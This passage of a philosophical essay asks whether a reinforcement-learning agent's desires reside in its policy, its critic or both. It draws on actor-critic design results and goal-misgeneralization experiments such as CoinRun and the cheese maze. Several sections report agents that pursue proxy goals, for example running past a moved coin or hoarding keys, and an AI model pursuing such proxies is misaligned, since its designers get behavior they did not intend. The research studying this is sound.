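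Even if the newer map is correct, and the ventral striatum evaluates while the dorsal striatum acts, this would still be a division of labor in learning. The ventral striatum might only train the rest. Showing that desire itself is divided would require evidence that the evaluating region contributes to what the animal pursues while it is pursuing it. The most relevant evidence is Atallah and colleagues' test session, which suggests that the ventral striatum does contribute. But the effect was mild, and a rat that chooses the wrong box may have lost some of its knowledge of the task rather than some of its desire for cereal.

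Devaluation supports the distributed view better, because the goal-directed rat must both represent the outcome and evaluate it when choosing. The world model does the first and the critic the second, as in a planning agent, and the dorsolateral striatum's habits are separate from both. The coin agent, by contrast, has something like a habit and nothing that represents the coin's worth while it runs.

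A policy could pass a devaluation test without a separate world model if its input included the information that the outcome had changed. For example, a language model with no critic may choose differently when its instructions state that a certain result is now harmful, even though its weights stay the same. Passing would show that the policy uses information about outcomes, but it would not show where inside the policy this happens.

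## Training experiments: policy and critic in one network or two

We can delete the critic, or swap it for another, only if it is separate from the policy. In many real agents, the two share most of their weights, and it isn't obvious that we can then ask which of them realizes the agent's desires.

### How designers lay out the parts

The simplest layout has separate networks for the policy and the critic. Each processes the screen image with its own weights, and the two interact only during training.

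The alternative is a shared trunk, a single network that turns the picture into a list of numbers called features. Two small output layers, called heads, take these features as input. The policy head computes a score for each action, and the value head estimates the return. Sharing saves computation, and what the trunk learns from one head's errors can help the other head. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) describes sharing as standard for agents that learn from images, as the coin agent does.

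An invented example shows how the critic can change the policy through the trunk. Suppose the trunk has one weight, w = 0.5, and one feature, which equals w when the end wall is in view and 0 otherwise. With the wall in view, the policy's score for going right is twice the feature, or 1.0. The score for going left is always 0, so the agent goes right with a probability of 73%. The critic's estimate is four times the feature, or 2.0, but the return is 3.0. With a step size of 0.05, correcting this error raises w by 0.05 × 1.0 × 4, to 0.7. The score for going right rises to 1.4 and its probability to 80%, without any update from the policy's own learning signal.

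If the designers blocked the critic's errors with an instruction called a stop-gradient, the critic would change only its own multiplier, from 4 to 4.025, and the agent would still go right 73% of the time.

MuZero, the successor to AlphaZero, adds a learned model to the shared policy and value network. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes its three functions. The first turns the agent's observations into an internal state. The second takes an internal state and an action and predicts the next internal state and the reward. The third computes a policy and a value from any internal state, real or predicted. A search uses all three to choose a move, and that choice becomes the training target for the policy.

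Training adjusts all of MuZero's weights together to predict rewards, values and policies. It doesn't train MuZero to predict what the screen will look like, as *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) points out. A MuZero agent playing CoinRun would therefore represent the coin in its world model only as far as this helped it predict rewards, values and its own moves. Because the critic's errors help shape what the world model represents, it is harder here to treat the world model as the agent's beliefs and the critic as its desires, as seemed natural earlier.

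### Which layout learns better

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, trained over 250,000 agents to move simulated bodies, varying more than 50 design choices. For the experiment on network layout, they drew 4,000 random combinations of settings for each of five tasks and trained three agents with each combination. They compared layouts by the 95th percentile of their scores, which is roughly what a designer could expect after trying 20 random combinations and keeping the best. Separate policy and critic networks appeared to do better than a shared network on four of the five tasks. The policy and critic also did best at different sizes. On one running task, the best policies had 16 to 32 units per layer, while the best critics had 256.

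Games with pictures gave a different result. In *Phasic Policy Gradient*, Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) found sharing critical on Procgen, a set of 16 computer-generated games that includes CoinRun. PPO with two separate networks made no visible progress on many of the games. Raileanu and Fergus's explanation is that the policy's learning signal is sparse and noisy, which makes it hard to learn what matters in a picture, while the critic's errors provide a denser and steadier signal.

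Cobbe and colleagues tried to keep that benefit without the interference. Their method uses two networks but adds a second value head to the policy network. For 32 rounds, the policy network trains only on the policy's signal. In the auxiliary phase that follows, it trains on the second value head's errors, while a penalty discourages changes in its action probabilities. The extra head is there only to help the policy network learn useful features, and the agent doesn't use its estimates for anything else. The method learned faster than PPO in nearly every game.

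They then combined the policy and critic in one network and used a stop-gradient to block the critic's errors except during the auxiliary phase. This did almost as well as two networks. Learning depended mostly on when the critic's errors reached the policy's weights, and much less on whether the policy and critic had separate weights.

*A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2025) reports a similar pattern with transformers, the type of network that language models use. Training was stable with separate networks and with a shared network that blocked the critic's errors, but it collapsed when both the policy's and the critic's errors reached the shared network. In language models, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found that giving the critic its own network worked clearly better than having it share one with the policy,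 but took more memory.

The results are mixed. *Relational Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing in High-Speed Railway Markets* (2026) blocks the policy's errors instead, so that only the critic's errors train the shared layers. This earned more revenue and varied less between runs in one simulated market, but training with both sets of errors earned more in the other.

These scores show that evaluating and acting are different tasks, and that training one network on both can push the same weights in different directions. They don't show where an agent's desires are.

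### Why a value estimate needs details that a policy should ignore

Raileanu and Fergus explain the conflict with two levels of Ninja, another Procgen game. The opening screens have the same platforms and bombs in the same places, but one background is black and the other is blue. The goal is always to the right, so the correct move is the same in both. But a typical PPO agent finishes the black level in 24 steps and the blue one in 50. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, so with γ at 0.99 the opening screen is worth 10 × 0.99²⁴, or about 7.9, in the black level and 10 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 6.1, in the blue one.

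The opening screen doesn't show how long the level is. The critic can get both estimates right only by memorizing something that identifies the level, such as the color of the background. That works for the training levels, but a new level with a black background might be very long. If the policy uses the same features, its moves may come to depend on background color too.

To fix this, they gave the critic its own network and had the policy network predict advantages instead of values. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the agent would usually do in that situation. Advantages depend much less on the length of the level than values do. Waiting for one step delays the goal by one step, which lowers the value by 1%, or about 0.08 points in the black level and 0.06 in the blue one. The difference between these reductions is 0.02, compared with a difference of 1.8 between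 the values.

They trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game and tested them on new ones, averaging over ten runs. With PPO's score set to 100, their method scored 162 on new levels and the method of Cobbe and colleagues scored 152. On the training levels, their method scored 131 and the method of Cobbe and colleagues scored 145. We would expect this if features learned from values help most in familiar levels, although the gap on new levels is not large compared with the variation between runs. In tests on four of the games, their method also did better than a version with a separate critic whose policy network still learned to predict values, so separating the networks was not enough by itself.

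They also found that PPO agents trained on more levels, up to 10,000, did better on new levels and had less accurate critics. This is weaker evidence, because more levels mean more to memorize, which would make the critic less accurate whether or not its accuracy had been hurting the policy.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) uses an invented example to show that the ideal features for the actor and the critic can be incompatible. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. It earns more for correct decisions, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. To act perfectly, the agent needs to know only whether to accept or reject the current part. To predict its return perfectly, it needs to know how many parts are left, but not whether the current one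 is defective. An agent that knew only what the ideal critic needs would do best to reject every part, since that avoids ending the episode early.

They also prove a limit on how much a policy can lose by recognizing its training levels. The gap between the average return on training levels and on all levels is at most

√( 2D² I / n )

Here n is the number of training levels, I is the information that the policy's features carry about which training level the agent is in, and D is twice the largest possible return. With 200 training levels and returns of at most 10, D is 20. If the features identify every level exactly, I is ln 200, or about 5.3, and the gap is at most about 4.6 points. If I is a tenth of that, the gap is at most about 1.5 points.

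To find out what real networks encode, they trained PPO agents on Procgen, some with a shared trunk and some with separate networks for the policy and critic, and estimated how much information the features carried about four things. The table shows how each estimate differed with separate networks.

| What the features reveal | Policy network | Critic network |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
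| The return that followed | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two successive steps | +23% | −48% |
| Whether one moment directly followed another | −96% | +324% |

When the policy and critic had separate networks, the policy's features specialized in actions and the critic's in how the level unfolds and how it will end. Two other methods showed the same tendency. The separate version also beat a shared one with four times as many weights, so its advantage didn't come from size. Cobbe and colleagues had found that plain PPO did better with a shared network on the same games. Details such as Garcin and colleagues' use of separate optimizers may explain the difference, so it isn't safe to conclude that separate networks learn better in general. The evidence that the policy and critic need different information is stronger.

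Recent designs rely on this difference. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) adopts Raileanu and Fergus's method because the agent has to work on new tasks. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) trains one policy in several environments at once and gives only the critic the environment's identity, so the critic can learn a different value for the same situation in each environment.

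The Ninja levels strengthen the earlier worry about platforms, which the coin agent's critic rated highly although the agent hardly wanted them. In both Ninja levels the agent does the same thing for the same reward, but its critic gives a higher estimate when the background is black. It would be just as odd to say that this agent wants black backgrounds.

### What separation leaves connected

In the table, the policy's features contained 37% more information about the return once the policy had its own network. This is puzzling because the critic's errors no longer reached the policy.

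Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. The policy might have become better at extracting information about value from the screen, by learning from a signal that the critic helped compute. Or the critic might have influenced where the agent went, so that the screens themselves contained more information about value. They found that the share of the available information captured by the policy's features hardly changed, but that the screens contained more information about the return than before. This favors the second explanation, at least for PPO.

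A critic with its own weights can steer the agent toward situations that make the critic's predictions easier, because PPO usually uses the critic as more than a baseline. Separate weights therefore don't make the policy and critic independent during training.

### Do desires have to be separable parts?

A more radical worry is that a trained network may contain no separate states that could be desires. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argue that people ordinarily think of beliefs and desires as distinct states, each with its own content, that can cause behavior separately.

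Their example is Alice, who goes to her office. She wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, who will be there. Either desire could have led her to go. We ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which one did, or whether both did. Perhaps her desire to send e-mail played no part on this occasion, though it would have brought her in if she hadn't wanted to see her assistant.

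They contrast this with a small network they trained to judge 16 statements such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs". It had 16 input units, four units in the middle and one output. After training, no weight or unit stood for any one statement, and nearly all of them contributed to every answer. They then trained a second network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, but no particular difference was the new belief. They say it makes no sense to ask whether the network's belief about dogs helped produce its answer about cats. They don't claim that human memory works like this, but they conclude that if it does, there are no beliefs, and they think the argument carries over to desires.

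Alice's question seems to apply to the coin agent. In training, it could have run to the right because it wanted the coin or because it wanted to reach the wall. If all the policy's weights contribute to every move, there may be no fact about which one it wanted.

One reply is that separate states may be present but hard to find. A word processor can scatter a sentence over many memory addresses, and a programmer who knew the addresses could still delete just that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues concede that finding a hidden code like this in a network would seriously undermine their argument, but they think their critics have to show that one is likely.

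Others have suggested that a belief is the pattern of activity in the middle units when the network considers a statement. Ramsey and colleagues answer that people keep their beliefs when they aren't using them, whereas a network has only one pattern at a time. A belief could instead be the network's lasting tendency to produce that pattern, but they reply that one such tendency can't be active while another is idle, because the same weights produce them all.

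Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, questions whether a desire spread across a network must therefore be inactive. The gene that causes sickle cell anemia has a distinct role in how the body develops, but the chemical structure that realizes it may have no distinct role in biochemistry. Similarly, a desire can have a distinct role in our explanations of behavior even if no distinct part of a network corresponds to it. She also cites a simple network by Forster and Saidel in which a single representation can be added or deleted even though many units encode it.

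Egan's reply is convincing against the claim that desires must be separate pieces of machinery. But it leaves open what would make it true that Alice went to the office because she wished to see her assistant, rather than because of the e-mail. For the coin agent, we can remove the coin or the wall from the picture and see whether the agent still runs to the right. If it does in both cases, either the coin or the wall was enough, and there may be no further fact about which one moved it. That would be a case of Lewis's equivocal state of mind, and no reason to deny that the agent wants anything.

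In Alice's case, Ramsey and colleagues ask whether one desire can be separated from another. The choice between the single-realizer view and the distributed view depends instead on whether the part that moves the agent can be separated from the part that evaluates or drives learning. A network could mix its desires together completely and still have a policy and a critic that are easy to tell apart.

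### Counting the parts

To decide whether an agent's policy and critic are two parts or one, we can ask at least three questions: whether they have separate weights, whether separate signals train them, and whether changing one leaves the other's behavior unchanged.

| Layout | Separate weights? | Separate training signals? | Separate effects when changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two networks | Yes | Yes, though the critic helps compute the policy's signal | Yes at any moment, but changing the critic affects the policy's later learning |
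| Two networks with an auxiliary phase | Yes, but the policy network has a value head too | Not in the auxiliary phase | Yes, and deleting the extra value head after training changes no moves |
| Shared trunk | Only the heads | No | Yes at the heads, but only sometimes in the trunk |
| Shared trunk with a stop-gradient | Only the heads | Yes | Yes at the heads, but only sometimes in the trunk |
| MuZero | Mostly not, though the dynamics function is distinct | No | Yes at the outputs, but a change to either output can change the move that the search chooses |

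Whether the policy and critic have separate weights is a poor guide to whether an agent's desires lie in one component or several. Cobbe and colleagues got nearly the same learning from one network as from two, and it would be odd if the agent's mind had a different number of parts in each case. Separate training signals help explain how the parts came about, but two agents with identical weights would do the same things however they were trained. The most relevant evidence about what realizes a desire now is the effect of changing particular parts of the agent.

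Even when the policy and critic share a trunk, a change to the trunk can affect the agent's moves without affecting its value estimate, or the reverse. Suppose the trunk has two features, x and y, the policy's score for going right is 2x, and the critic's estimate is 4x + 3y. Raising y changes the estimate but not the moves. Raising x by 0.1 and lowering y by 0.133 changes the moves but leaves the estimate almost unchanged. If the estimate were just 4x, any change to the trunk that affected one would affect the other.

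This test is rather easy to pass, because a trunk with hundreds of features can change in many ways that affect only one head. It would be more convincing if one output changed without the other in ordinary play, with no intervention. This happens in the Ninja levels, where the critic's estimate differs between the two opening screens but the right move is the same.

On balance, a shared trunk doesn't favor the distributed view, which needs distinct components as much as the single-realizer view does. If the policy and the critic were so entangled that nothing could change one without changing the other, they would be one component, and the single-realizer view would be true, though not in the way anyone intended. The question still makes sense when the two share a trunk, unless "component" means a set of weights that does only one job. We can usually tell the policy from the critic by what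 each does, and the trunk is part of the total realizer of whatever either of them realizes.

Sharing a trunk complicates the deletion test, because deleting the value head leaves the trunk's features in place. If the trunk had learned to track the distance to the coin to predict the return, it would still track that distance after the deletion, and the policy head could be using it to choose moves. Someone who locates desire in the critic could then say that the part that evaluates is still there and that the developers removed only its numerical output.

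## Behavioral tests: agents whose policy and critic disagree in new environments

A policy and a critic learn from the same screens and rewards, and in many agents they share a trunk, so one might expect them to favor the same things. This is hard to check during training in CoinRun, because the coin is always next to the end wall. Once researchers move the coin, they can see where the agent goes and, if they record the critic's estimates, whether the critic assigns that place a high value.

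### What each view predicts

The views make predictions only if we assume that an agent's desires help explain where it goes. The table shows what each view then predicts when the coin moves and the policy and critic favor different places.

| View | Learning off | Learning on | Search before each move |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy realizes desire | The agent goes where its policy heads, and the critic's estimates don't help to predict its moves | The agent starts out the same way, and any later change of course is a change in what it wants | Search makes the agent better at reaching what its policy already favors |
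| The critic realizes desire | The agent heads for the place its critic rates highest and stays near it | The agent moves toward that place as its behavior catches up with its desire | The agent heads for that place at once |
| Both realize desire together | The agent goes where its policy heads, but its desires conflict | The conflict shrinks as the policy and the critic come to agree | The agent's course depends on both, and on how long it searches |

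The coin agent's critic has no connection to the controls once training ends, but it helped to train the policy. If the policy had absorbed the critic's ranking of places, the critic would still predict well where the agent goes. Whether that happens depends on what real training produces, so the result with learning off does not follow just from the critic being disconnected.

The views are harder to tell apart if the agent keeps learning, because all three predict that its behavior will drift toward the option the critic rates highest. They disagree about whether its desires change along the way, and behavior alone won't settle that. An agent that searches would be the best test case, since the policy view predicts that it will keep its course and the critic view predicts that it will change course immediately.

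### Moving the coin

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, measured how often an agent trained to get a coin still gets it when the coin has moved. Like Langosco and colleagues, they trained the agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps with the coin always at the right-hand end. They then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that ignores the screen and switches at random between running right, jumping right and moving down and to the right got the coin almost as often, in 55.50% of levels.

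A gap of 3.6 percentage points would rarely arise by chance over so many levels. But the trained agent also avoids monsters and pits, so it survives longer and bumps into more coins, and Armstrong and colleagues think this could explain the whole difference. In one level, the agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it while the coin was visible behind the agent.

The replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* used a cleaner control, which made the coin invisible in the test levels. The agent earned almost the same reward as when it could see the coin. The replication also used a learning algorithm other than PPO, so the failure isn't specific to one training method. The result suggests that the slight influence of the coin that Langosco and colleagues found doesn't appear in every agent.

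Placing the coin at random in a few training levels mostly corrected the coin agent's behavior, but agents in a maze game needed much more varied training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained new agents with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner, and widened that region step by step. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner was no longer a reliable way to find the cheese.

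### Examining the critic separately

The agents acted through their policies in these tests, so the results show what the policies had learned. To test the critic, Langosco and colleagues collected 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without, and averaged the critic's estimates for each group. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The researchers also calculated which pixels affected the estimate most, and the end wall's pixels had at least as much effect as the coin's.

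So the critic had not learned to track the coin either. On this evidence, it could have learned the same substitute as the policy. The researchers built levels with an end wall that the character could walk through, to separate "go right" from "go to the wall". The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had usually been in training, and lower on the far side.

In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right, though the true rate could still be as low as about 97%. If it had pursued what its critic rated highest, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the policy and the critic had learned different goals, and that the policy's goal was "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", meaning that the critic learned a poor stand-in for the coin and the policy then learned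 a poor stand-in for what the critic valued.

This counts against the idea that the policy had learned the critic's ranking. The two had shared a trunk and 200 million steps of training, yet a single change to the levels made them disagree.

The result is ambiguous evidence about the agent's desires, for two reasons. No training level showed the far side of an end wall, so the critic's lower estimates there could be a response to an unfamiliar image rather than an evaluation of the location. The policy was also in an unfamiliar situation. Training levels ended as soon as the character took the coin, so the policy never had to learn when to stop, and the agent may keep running without wanting to be anywhere in particular.

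The other reason is that a critic's estimate is a forecast of reward. In training, being next to the wall meant 10 points were about to arrive. A high estimate at a wall with no coin might therefore mean that the critic predicts a coin there, as it would if somebody had hidden the coin. On that reading, the critic has a false belief about where the reward is and hasn't come to value walls.

### If the agent kept learning

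Langosco and colleagues tested their agent with learning off. The TD error suggests what would have happened at the permeable wall with learning on. Suppose the critic's estimate is 10 at the wall and 6 just past it, and the discount is 0.999, as in training. Staying at the wall for a step gives δ = 0 + 0.999 × 10 − 10 = −0.01, while walking through gives δ = 0 + 0.999 × 6 − 10, or about −4.0. Further training would make walking through much less likely, and the agent would start to linger at the wall.

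But the critic would be learning too. With a step size of 0.1, each walk through the wall would lower the critic's estimate for the wall by 0.4, because the expected coin didn't appear. The agent would linger only if the policy changed before the critic did, and only until the critic learned that walls without coins earn nothing. Someone who locates desires in the critic could say that a desire briefly showed in the agent's behavior and then faded, while someone who locates them in the policy could say that the agent briefly acquired a new desire.

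In one of the games in *Goal Misgeneralization*, the agent keeps learning while it acts. It earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more are left. At first, the agent is so bad at chopping that getting better at it always increases its reward. Once it is good, it chops every tree it can, and in most copies of the game the trees disappear. The agent then earns almost no reward for a long time before it learns to leave enough trees standing. When the researchers changed the game so that trees never grew back once they were all gone, the agent still chopped them all down and could not recover.

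So further learning can correct a wrong goal, but it may be slow, and some mistakes are permanent. The experiment doesn't show which component caused the delay. The critic may have kept overrating chopping, or it may have corrected its estimates long before the policy changed.

### What agents come to pursue

The substitute can also be an object rather than a place. In a maze game that Langosco and colleagues call Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and opening each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test this ratio was reversed, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the keys displayed in a corner of the screen to show what it was carrying.

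In this game, the agent treated keys as valuable for their own sake, though they were only useful for getting a reward. Its critic could easily have made the same mistake, because keys in the training levels reliably led to rewards. Nobody reported the critic's estimates, but they may well have agreed with the policy, unlike those of the coin agent's critic.

An agent's policy can also fall anywhere between two goals. In another game from *Goal Misgeneralization*, the agent collects apples for reward while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields that destroy monsters on contact. One agent trained on episodes of only 25 steps, in which monsters are almost always present, and then played for 200 steps. After it had destroyed the monsters, shields were useless, but it kept collecting them and so collected fewer apples than it could have. It still collected more apples than it would have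 if it had cared only about shields, so neither "it wants apples" nor "it wants shields" describes it well.

Agents that misgeneralize can still be consistent. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents with PPO to find colored shapes in small mazes. Some agents trained on one goal object, such as a red cross, and others trained on one and then another. The researchers then tested the agents on pairs of objects, including colors and shapes that no agent had trained on, in new mazes. They ran each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs and recorded which object it reached first.

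To measure consistency, the researchers gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores. If the agent picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, it should pick A over C about 88% of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that usually picked A over B, B over C, and C over A. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

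Each agent had learned only to reach one object at a time, yet it behaved as if it ranked objects it had never had to choose between. These agents chose their moves without a critic, so a policy can produce consistent preferences by itself. This matters for the single-realizer view because one might expect a ranking to come from a critic. The critic may have helped create these preferences during training, but Brown and Young measured only behavior.

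### Why one substitute and not another

Brown and Young also looked at which features of a goal their agents carried over to new objects. Overall, shape mattered more than color. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest. Langosco and colleagues found that color mattered more in a maze where an agent had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Offered a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The two studies used different shapes, colors and networks, so there may be no general rule about color and shape. In both studies, agents picked up whichever feature their networks learned most readily, though the reward did not favor it.

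The order of training also mattered. Agents still favored features of their first goal after training on a second, even one without those features. If the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value it more, and they learned to value the second goal's new feature less than they otherwise would have. Brown and Young could predict much of this with a small mathematical model in which a few numbers represent how much the agent values each feature and change during simulated training.

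This is a problem for the view that the reward an agent last trained on fixes its desires. It is also a reason to doubt that an agent in a new environment has no real preferences until training supplies them.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain mathematically why rare counterexamples may not be enough. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner earns 1 in the other 99%, so it averages at least 0.99. If training tends to stop within 0.02 of the best possible score, it may well settle on that policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such a policy can always pass as nearly optimal when the share of levels that separate the two goals is no larger than the margin of error in training.

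Their remedy is to train on levels where the agent does badly compared with the best it could do, a shortfall they call regret. A mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there, and a regret of up to 1 when it isn't. An algorithm that looks for high regret therefore picks more and more levels with the cheese elsewhere, where going to the corner earns no reward. In theory, an agent that keeps its worst-case regret close to the minimum can't misgeneralize on any mix of levels from the same game.

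In practice the remedy helped but didn't always work. With ordinary training, agents in two of three maze games learned the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels separated it from the right one. In the third game, 1% was enough. With regret-based training, agents in the cheese maze learned the right goal at 1%. The most advanced version, which could edit levels and was given the best possible score for each, succeeded in all three games whenever at least one level in 100,000 separated the goals. But when that version had to estimate the best score from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. If no training level separated the goals, the methods failed unless they could create such levels by editing.

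Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention using a critic's predictions to estimate regret as a possible improvement. The coin agent suggests a risk, because its critic gave the end wall a high estimate whether or not a coin was there. An algorithm that relied on that critic would estimate little regret in the levels where the agent fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how many points the agents earned, so their results don't show whether regret-based training corrected the critic as well as the policy.

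Armstrong and colleagues tried a different remedy, using a proprietary algorithm from their company, Aligned AI. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward. The algorithm then produced two guesses about what had earned points in training, which amounted to getting to the right and getting the coin. A person looked at an image for each guess and picked the coin. After 100,000 more training steps on that guess, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of new levels. When it trained on the average of the two guesses instead, with no human choice, it got the coin in 65.42%.

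The extra training was one two-thousandth of the original amount, which suggests that the standard agent already had most of the skill it needed to reach coins but used it for something else. However, this experiment changed the training reward, so it doesn't separate the policy's goal from the critic's.

### Agents that plan

The critic's influence ought to show in planning. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of how the world changes and a model of what is rewarding. Improving the world model would normally make the agent more competent in new situations, but if the reward model were biased, the agent would pursue the wrong goal more competently. By the same reasoning, a planning agent whose critic had come to value end walls would reach them more skillfully as its predictions improved.

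That reasoning assumes the agent can still predict well after the shift, and there is reason to doubt this for MuZero, a planner that learns its own world model. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that training MuZero's model also pushes it toward correct values for the policy that collected the data. The result does not establish how accurate the model is for policies that act very differently.

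He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured this accuracy. They trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For situations from the agents' own play, they compared the reward a sequence of moves earned over the next few steps with the reward the learned model predicted. The predictions were very good over one or two steps but noticeably worse over five or ten, even for the moves the agent itself would make.

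They also tested every possible sequence of moves of a given length from each situation (256 sequences in Cart Pole, with two moves and eight steps). The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the error. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also poor at judging the better policies that the same agents learned later. A planner with such a model can't find a good new course of action by searching longer, because the model doesn't show that it is good.

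To see how much the model contributed to planning, He and colleagues let the agents search without guidance from the policy, so the search at first treated all moves alike. This failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked to some extent in Cart Pole, but much less well than the same search using the game's true rules. When the policy guided the search, the agents did better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, given enough simulations, but not in Breakout. In Cart Pole, the policy also kept the search on moves where the model made smaller errors.

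In addition to the role described for AlphaZero-style search, the policy in MuZero therefore keeps the search where the model's predictions can be trusted. This second role has more to do with belief than desire. Removing it makes the agent incompetent, but there is no sign that the agent starts pursuing a different goal.

This makes the critic view's prediction harder to test. Suppose a planning version of the coin agent has always run right, and the coin is now on the left. Its world model was trained on few sequences of leftward moves, so it may predict their results wrongly, even if the critic would rate the coin's position highly. If the agent still runs right, the policy may have outweighed the critic, or the world model may have failed to predict that moving left would reach the coin.

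He and colleagues didn't test the critic. Their measure of accuracy added up predicted rewards and left out the critic's estimates. In the search experiments, they replaced the critic with random play inside the learned model so that the critic's quality wouldn't affect the results. This was a sensible way to study the world model, but we can't tell from their results whether a planner follows its critic in states it doesn't usually visit.

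*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* examines how much planning contributes to MuZero's overall performance. On a scale where 0% is an untrained policy and 100% is full MuZero, a version that looked only one step ahead scored a median of 46.7%. Deeper search raised the median to 68.5% when used only to produce better training targets, and to 66.7% when used only to choose moves during training. The paper concludes that planning helps mostly while the agent is learning. He et al., by contrast, found that planning substantially affected how their agents acted throughout training.

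The same work trained agents on different numbers of mazes in a simplified Pacman game, then tested them in unfamiliar mazes, some from the same generator as the training mazes and some from a different one. Planning could make up for small shifts if the agent had a good enough model, but it didn't produce strong generalization by itself.

Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, found a larger benefit on CoinRun and the other Procgen games. They trained MuZero on 500 levels of each game and compared it with a Q-learning agent of the same design but without planning. MuZero did better on new levels, and training it to predict more about what it would see next helped further. But the new levels came from the same generator as the old ones, with the coin still at the end, so a planner can do very well on them while valuing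 only the wall. The same improvements helped less in a set of robot-arm tasks where the agents had to handle new reward functions.

### What behavior can't show

The permeable wall test ruled out one description of the coin agent, that it wants to be at the wall, but not others. The agent might want to be as far right as possible or to keep moving, or it might just repeat the movements that had always worked. A new level could distinguish between some of these, but one can always think of another goal that fits everything the agent has done so far.

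Langosco and colleagues propose a way to determine at least whether an agent is pursuing a goal. They compare how probable its observed path is under two explanations. In the first, it is an agent trying to reach some goal from a list of candidates. In the second, it is what they call a device, which responds to each input by a fixed rule. The path counts as goal-directed if it is more probable under the first explanation.

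They tested this on paths they had generated in a small grid. The agent explanation made a path that led to the goal's old location about eight million times as probable as the non-agent explanation did. For a path that wandered at random after the start had moved, the method gave only about a 7% chance that the traveler was an agent. The calculation is feasible because a small grid has few possible goals. A game like CoinRun would have an enormous number, and the researchers say the method quickly becomes impractical. The method also evaluates the behavior of the whole system, so even clear evidence that something is an agent wouldn't show which component holds its goal.

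A wrong goal can also look like incompetence. To tell them apart, *Goal Misgeneralization* requires that the agent be able to do the intended task after a little extra training. In one of its examples, an agent in a 3D world must visit colored spheres in an order it doesn't know in advance, and it learns to follow a partner that visits them correctly. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is incompetence. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner skillfully from one penalty to the next and scored much worse than an agent moving at random.

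This example also helps with the remaining worry, that the agent has the right goal but misperceives the scene. The sphere agent received its past rewards as input, so information that it was going wrong was available at every step. Misperception is therefore a less convincing explanation for its behavior than for that of the coin agent, which may fail to recognize a coin in an unusual place. Still, the sphere agent's policy may never have learned to use the penalties, because following the partner had worked so well in training. To find out whether an agent registers the coin, researchers need to look at the representations inside its networks.

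The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* doesn't require that a model have "an internal representation of a goal, or a 'desire' to pursue it". The paper even applies it to a language model that had seen ten worked examples of arithmetic problems, each with two unknown quantities, and then asked "What's 6?" when a problem had no unknowns. The model picked up this habit without a reward or a critic. Because the definition covers this case, it can't by itself help us decide whether an agent's desires lie in its policy or its critic.

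### Which predictions held

With learning turned off, the agents went where their policies took them, as the policy view and the distributed view both predict. The critic view's prediction failed in the permeable-wall experiment, the only one that measured both components. That experiment covered a single game and a single kind of agent, whose policy and critic shared a trunk, and the critic's high estimates may have been mistaken forecasts. But anyone who accepts the result and still holds the critic view has to say that the agent wanted to be at the wall and left it every time.

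The same experiment can't distinguish the policy view from the distributed view, because both predict the same moves. The two views differ over whether the critic's different ranking was a conflict within the agent's desires or only a leftover from training. Brown and Young found consistent preferences in their agents, which makes a policy on its own look more like something with desires but doesn't show that the critic contributes nothing.

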